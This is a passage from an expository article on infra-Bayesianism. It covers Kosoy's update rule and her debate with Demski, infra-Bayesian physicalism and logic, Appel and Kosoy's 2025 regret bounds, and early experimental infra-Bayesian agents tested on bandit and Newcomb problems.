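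A drawback is that the offset depends on the agent's goals and on what it would have done in histories that never happened. Two infra-Bayesian agents that start with the same beliefs and see the same evidence can end up with different beliefs because they have different goals, which is not true of Bayesian agents or logical inductors. Kosoy later considered the update rule less important, and wrote that good learning algorithms seemed to matter more in practice. Brittany Gelb's introductory series, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, uses only sets of ordinary probability distributions for simplicity.

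### Changing one's mind without new evidence

Dynamic consistency is not always desirable. Kosoy accepted that an agent may have good reason to trust its later self's reasoning over its current reasoning, for example because the later self will have run more programs.

Demski made a similar point in 2021. Someone may sleep on a problem and wake up with a firmer opinion without being able to name anything new they have learned. A logical inductor's prices can change in this way, whereas the infra-Bayesian rule changes beliefs only after an observation. Kosoy replied that a Turing reinforcement learner can do something equivalent, because it also updates on the outputs of programs. Someone who saw only its beliefs about the outside world would see them change for no apparent reason, because the evidence came from computations.

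Demski accepted that one can describe such changes as updates on hidden evidence, but he wanted a theory that didn't have to specify that evidence. The logical induction criterion permits any price change that leaves efficient traders unable to exploit the market. Demski suspected that a broader theory would contain both approaches, perhaps as a market with separate prices for buying and selling. An incomplete model already behaves a little like such a market. If the model allows any probability of rain between 0.3 and 0.6, a maximin agent will pay up to 30 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains, but won't sell one for less than 60 cents. Neither Demski nor Kosoy had a formal version of the broader theory.

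The transparent version of Newcomb's problem shows another difference between the two approaches. The agent can see into both boxes, and Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small box after seeing the large one full. Kosoy's method gives the agent a bonus for proving Murphy's guess wrong. But Murphy can guess that the agent would take both boxes, which leaves the large box empty. The agent then never sees the large box full, so it cannot prove the guess wrong and gets only $1,000.

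One reader took this failure as a sign that the theory covers which actions do well across a range of probabilities but leaves out what the agent's program logically brings about. Kosoy saw some truth in this, because her agents' beliefs must take a form that an agent can learn and can't be a ready-made system of logical relationships. This restriction is reasonable for a theory of learners, but it excludes some of the cases that had led decision theorists to logic.

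### Joint beliefs about the world and programs

In 2021, Kosoy introduced *infra-Bayesian physicalism*, which includes computation in the agent's hypotheses. Hypotheses in reinforcement learning usually describe what the agent will observe after different actions. A physicalist hypothesis instead describes the world from the outside, with the agent as part of it. It is a joint belief about the state of the physical world and the outputs of programs. In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Filan and Kosoy discuss how this helps with *naturalized induction*, the problem of how an agent should form beliefs about a world that contains it.

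For example, let P be a program that computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd. One hypothesis is that a certain lamp is on if P outputs "odd" and off if P outputs "even". An agent that believes this can run P to find out whether the lamp is on without seeing it. It can also look at the lamp to learn whether the digit is odd without doing the calculation. Another hypothesis is that the lamp is on regardless of what P outputs, in which case the lamp and the digit provide no information about each other.

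The two hypotheses also differ on whether the physical world runs P. Kosoy counts a program as running, roughly, if the physical state would have been impossible had the program's output been different. P therefore runs if the lamp follows P, but not if the lamp is always on, because then the lamp would be on whatever P's output was. The agent's hypotheses also cover its own program, so it can locate itself in the world by finding where that program runs. It doesn't need a separate rule to connect physical states with its observations.

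Physicalism deals with logical uncertainty directly, because an agent can be unsure what a program outputs until it runs it. Kosoy had used a hypothesis of the same form in 2019, in which one coin toss determined both a digit of π and whether Omega asks for money. Physicalism mainly provides a way to represent such beliefs. It does not explain why 1 in 10 is a good probability for an uncomputed decimal digit, or how soon an agent should find a pattern in a program's outputs. Logical induction explains this probability in the limit, if the digits are pseudorandom. Physicalism does not need proofs, because its mathematical facts are the outputs of programs.

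### Logic as a language for hypotheses

Formal logic returned as a way to build hypotheses when Kosoy proposed an *infra-Bayesian logic*, which others developed further in 2023. Each sentence in this logic stands for a set of probability distributions. Joining two sentences with "and" gives the distributions that their sets share. Joining them with "or" gives the distributions in either set, plus all their weighted averages, because the result has to be convex. One sentence follows from another if its set contains the other's.

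The probability of rain provides a simple example. "At least 0.3" and "at most 0.6" combine to give "between 0.3 and 0.6", as in ordinary logic. But "exactly 0.2 or exactly 0.8" covers everything from 0.2 to 0.8, including 0.5, which fits neither part. Some laws of ordinary logic therefore fail, such as the equivalence of "C and (A or B)" and "(C and A) or (C and B)". If A, B and C give rain probabilities of exactly 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, then the first expression allows 0.5, while the second allows no probability at all.

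Kosoy wanted to describe environments concisely. A list of axioms, with symbols for an initial state and for the effect of each action, can define an incomplete model that an agent could learn. The prior could then favour hypotheses with short descriptions, as Solomonoff induction favours short programs. She would allow abbreviations in these descriptions, because writing out every repeated term in full can make them exponentially longer. The details were unfinished. She noted, for instance, that her definition required "and" to be continuous, but it is not continuous on infinite spaces.

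An agent can use logic to state hypotheses without using it to prove theorems. For example, it could hold the hypothesis "between 0.3 and 0.6", test it against the weather and act on it without deriving a sentence from axioms. This use of logic is compatible with Kosoy's 2019 objection, which was to agents that prove theorems about programs.

The separation isn't complete, because an agent with a set of axioms may need to check whether they contradict one another. This check is a kind of deduction, and in ordinary propositional logic no known method is fast in every case. Kosoy conjectured that the check becomes easy for a restricted class of infra-Bayesian hypotheses, those closed under extending straight lines as well as averaging.

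Her evidence comes from a similar logic in which sentences stand for flat spaces through a common point, such as lines and planes. "And" is the intersection of two spaces and "or" is the smallest space that contains both. The dimensions then obey

$$\dim(A \wedge B) + \dim(A \vee B) = \dim A + \dim B$$

Two different lines through a point meet only at that point, which has dimension 0, and together span a plane, which has dimension 2, so both sides equal 2. Kosoy suggested testing a set of axioms for consistency by checking whether any assignment of dimensions satisfies all the equations and inequalities of this kind, which computers can do quickly. Every consistent set of axioms passes the test, but she had only a partial argument that every inconsistent set fails it.

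She hoped that the approach would join symbolic reasoning to learning from experience. MIRI had a similar hope for infra-Bayesianism as a whole. *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy*, an announcement for a discussion event, quotes MIRI's list of problems to which the theory seemed applicable, including combining probability with logic. In 2021 Kosoy suggested using a version of infra-Bayesian logic to study Troll Bridge, but did not know what would come of it.

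### How fast an agent can learn

In 2019 Kosoy wanted her agents to earn, in the long run, at least what any true model in their prior guarantees. She already had a simple method for a finite list of models when time is divided into separate episodes. For each episode, the agent picks a model and follows that model's best policy. Trying models one by one is slow if there are many of them. In 2025, Appel and Kosoy proved much more general results about how quickly an agent can learn.

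In each of T rounds, their agent takes an action, makes an observation and gets a reward between 0 and 1. A model M assigns every action a convex set of probability distributions over observations. The environment may choose any member of that set, and its choice may depend on everything that has happened so far. If f^M(a) is the worst expected reward that M allows for action a, the agent's regret against M is

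$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,M,T)=\max_{\theta\,\models\,M}\Bigl(T\max_a f^M(a)-\mathbb{E}_{\theta,\pi}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Bigr]\Bigr)$$

where θ ranges over the environments consistent with M and r_t is the reward in round t.

Suppose that under one model the left lever gives an average reward of at least 0.7, and under another the right lever gives at least 0.75. If both models are true, an agent with low regret against both must average about 0.75 or more. The environment could offer much higher rewards on some rounds, but the agent doesn't have to exploit them. Measuring regret against the best action in hindsight would be stricter, but in some environments of this kind that regret must grow exponentially with episode length.

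The theory also covers episodes with many steps, because an action can be a whole policy for an episode. However, each model guarantees the same reward in every round regardless of earlier rounds, so the theory doesn't have to deal with traps, which are mistakes an agent can't recover from.

#### A market inside the agent

To choose an action, the agent needs a forecast of what each action will lead to. It gets this from a market similar to the one in logical induction. Each model has a bettor that profits if the model is true and the forecast keeps falling outside it. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens, which means no bettor can profit indefinitely.

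For example, suppose that under one model a coin lands heads at least 70 per cent of the time, and the forecast is 50 per cent. The algorithm multiplies the wealth of that model's bettor by about 1.20 after heads and 0.80 after tails. With 1,000 models, the bettor starts with 1/2,000 of the total wealth. If the coin really landed heads 70 per cent of the time and the forecast stayed at 50 per cent, the bettor would typically hold all the wealth after about 120 rounds, so the forecast has to move before then.

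The total error of the forecasts relative to any true model, measured by a squared distance between distributions, is at most

$$\ln\frac{2N}{\delta}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of models. For 1,000 models and δ = 0.01, this is about 12.2, however many rounds there are. Doubling the number of models adds only about 0.7. Appel and Kosoy note that this is close to the corresponding bound for Bayesian updating, which requires the true environment to be among the hypotheses.

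Accuracy in this sense isn't enough for good decisions. If the true model specifies only that a lever's reward is at least 0.7, a forecast of 0.9 is consistent with the model even if the reward is always 0.8. An agent could keep choosing this lever and keep getting less than the forecast. The market therefore includes a pessimistic bettor that profits whenever forecasts overestimate the reward.

#### The gap between the bounds

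The agent also has to balance earning reward against learning which models are true. Appel and Kosoy measure how hard this is with a *decision-estimation coefficient*, adapted from earlier work on ordinary models. Roughly, it is the largest shortfall in reward that could result from models the agent cannot yet distinguish from its forecast. A model counts as indistinguishable if it is within ε of the forecast. If the coefficient shrinks quickly as ε gets smaller, better forecasts soon lead to better decisions.

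The upper bound limits the regret of a particular algorithm. The lower bound is the least regret that any algorithm can guarantee. These figures, which omit constants, logarithms and the regret added by forecasting, show a gap between the two bounds.

| Coefficient shrinks like | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret | Upper and lower bounds for a million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | None from this theorem | 1,000 and none |
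| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) | 31,600 and 1,000 |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) | 100,000 and 31,600 |

The bounds are still good enough to determine whether useful learning is possible. If the coefficient shrinks more slowly than every power of ε, no algorithm can keep regret below T^c for any fixed c < 1. If it shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε, and the agent has a good enough forecaster, the algorithm can keep regret below T^c for some fixed c < 1.

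Appel and Kosoy apply the theory to two known problems. One comes from Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), where models correspond to points in a space with Z dimensions. The new bound grows in proportion to Z instead of Z², so with 20 dimensions it is about 20 times smaller. The other is learning in episodes of H steps with S states and A actions, where an opponent partly controls what happens next. The new regret bound is about

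$$H\sqrt{S^3AT}$$

again without logarithms. The best earlier bound grew like T^(2/3), so the new one is better when there are enough episodes. But it grows faster with the number of states, and the earlier result applied under slightly weaker assumptions.

These theorems deliver much of what Kosoy promised in 2019. Her agents can learn from true but incomplete models while acting, and the bounds apply after a finite number of rounds, unlike the guarantees for logical inductors. The theorems do not address computing time. The algorithm is not efficient, and Appel and Kosoy leave open whether an efficient one could match its regret in the episodic problem.

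This omission matters for logical uncertainty. The theorems cover some agents that learn by running programs, since a program's output could count as an observation. But they don't limit how much an agent may calculate between rounds, and an agent with unlimited time could compute a digit of π instead of guessing it. The theorems are therefore about uncertainty over the environment, and they don't prove Kosoy's conjecture that an agent could learn mathematical facts by using computing time instead of experience.

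The market in the 2025 algorithm connects the result with logical induction. In 2019 Kosoy had doubted that her forecasting method mattered much for an agent that acts, but the 2025 algorithm uses the market to make forecasts and then chooses actions with the infra-Bayesian standard of regret. Kosoy was encouraged that two theories that grew out of work on logical uncertainty fitted together this way. She added that a fuller treatment of logical uncertainty would need metacognition, in which an agent chooses what to compute.

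#### Learning as an argument for maximin

Kosoy has also looked for a new justification of maximin. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* mentions a familiar argument from psychology. Whichever colour wins, people often prefer to bet on an urn in which they know half the balls are red rather than on one with an unknown mixture. A Bayesian who considers the colours equally likely in the unknown urn should be indifferent between the two urns. This is evidence about how people behave, but it doesn't establish that their preference is rational.

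Kosoy's own approach is to ask which decision rules would let an agent learn. Maximin does so for some natural classes of models, as does a rule that takes a fixed weighted average of the best and worst cases. With a weight of 1/4 on the best case, a model that allows average rewards from 0.3 to 0.7 would have a value of 0.4. Rules under which extra possibilities never make a model worse also work, but they amount to assuming that the environment cooperates. Many other rules fail. Kosoy left open whether any further rules work, and thought that a proof that none do would be a new kind of argument for maximin, though it would still permit some weight on the best case.

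### The first working agents

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they say is the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner. An infradistribution usually has infinitely many members, but only its corners are needed to find the worst case. The update rule creates no new corners, so the program can store a short list of corners and update each one.

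The agent first had only a single affine measure, so worst-case reasoning had no effect. Its choices and regret exactly matched those of a Bayesian agent in four games with two levers.

In the next test, the left lever gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the right lever with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities changed each round according to unknown and possibly adversarial rules. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the right lever, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4. Its regret can reach 0.3 per round, if the left lever's probability is 0.7 and the right's is 0.4. A Bayesian agent that always chose the left lever could have a regret of 0.5 per round. But this comparison depends on giving the Bayesian agent an unfortunate prior. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that with a uniform prior it would choose the right lever too. The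 infra-Bayesian agent also learns nothing here, and would keep choosing the right lever even if the left had always given a higher reward.

They also tested Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and possibly $10 in the other. Taking only the second box has a higher expected payoff if the predictor is right more than 55 per cent of the time, and the agent switched to one box at that accuracy. An agent using evidential decision theory would also take one box when the predictor is accurate enough. The tested agent already knew the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the prediction depended on its policy, so the experiment confirms that the program calculates correctly but doesn't show that an agent can learn how the predictor works.

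#### A lever with a trap

The last experiment does involve learning. One lever gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent doesn't know which is which. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the 0.7 lever. The infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which lever is which, but none for whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agents in the table choose the action with the highest expected reward.

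| Share of risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The infra-Bayesian agent does as well as a Bayesian agent with the right prior, and far better than one that badly underestimates the risk. Exploring by posterior sampling hardly helps the mistaken Bayesian agent, whose median regret is still 595.2.

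These regrets are consistent with runs of 100 rounds and a 1 per cent chance of disaster at each pull of the dangerous lever. If so, the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse lever in about 99 of 100 rounds when the world was safe, so its regret there was nearly as large as possible. A Bayesian agent that knew which lever had the higher payoff would also avoid that lever if it assigned a probability above 4 per cent to a risky world, because the lever's expected payoff would then fall below 0.3. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage is therefore that it guards against a prior that gives a serious danger a probability below 4 per cent.

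The result also depends on which uncertainties the designers left to Murphy instead of assigning them probabilities. In a discussion of the 2020 essays, Appel considered an agent that plays a gambling game and worries about a meteor. If it gives 95 per cent probability to the normal game and 5 per cent to a meteor that kills it whatever it does, the meteor has no effect on its choices. But if it assigns no probability to the meteor and leaves the possibility open, it plans for the worst case and may spend its time saying goodbye to people. Aryal and colleagues treated the trap in this second way. Had they given their agent a prior over safe and risky worlds, it would have behaved like one of the Bayesian agents.

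The program handles only small sets of hypotheses and problems with finitely many outcomes, and the agent's actions never change the situation it faces next. Aryal and colleagues say that their regret bounds grow in proportion to the number of rounds, so these agents do not demonstrate the slower growth that Appel and Kosoy proved possible. The agents are uncertain only about levers, dangers and predictions, and none of them has a computer to run programs on or has to bet on a mathematical fact it has not worked out.
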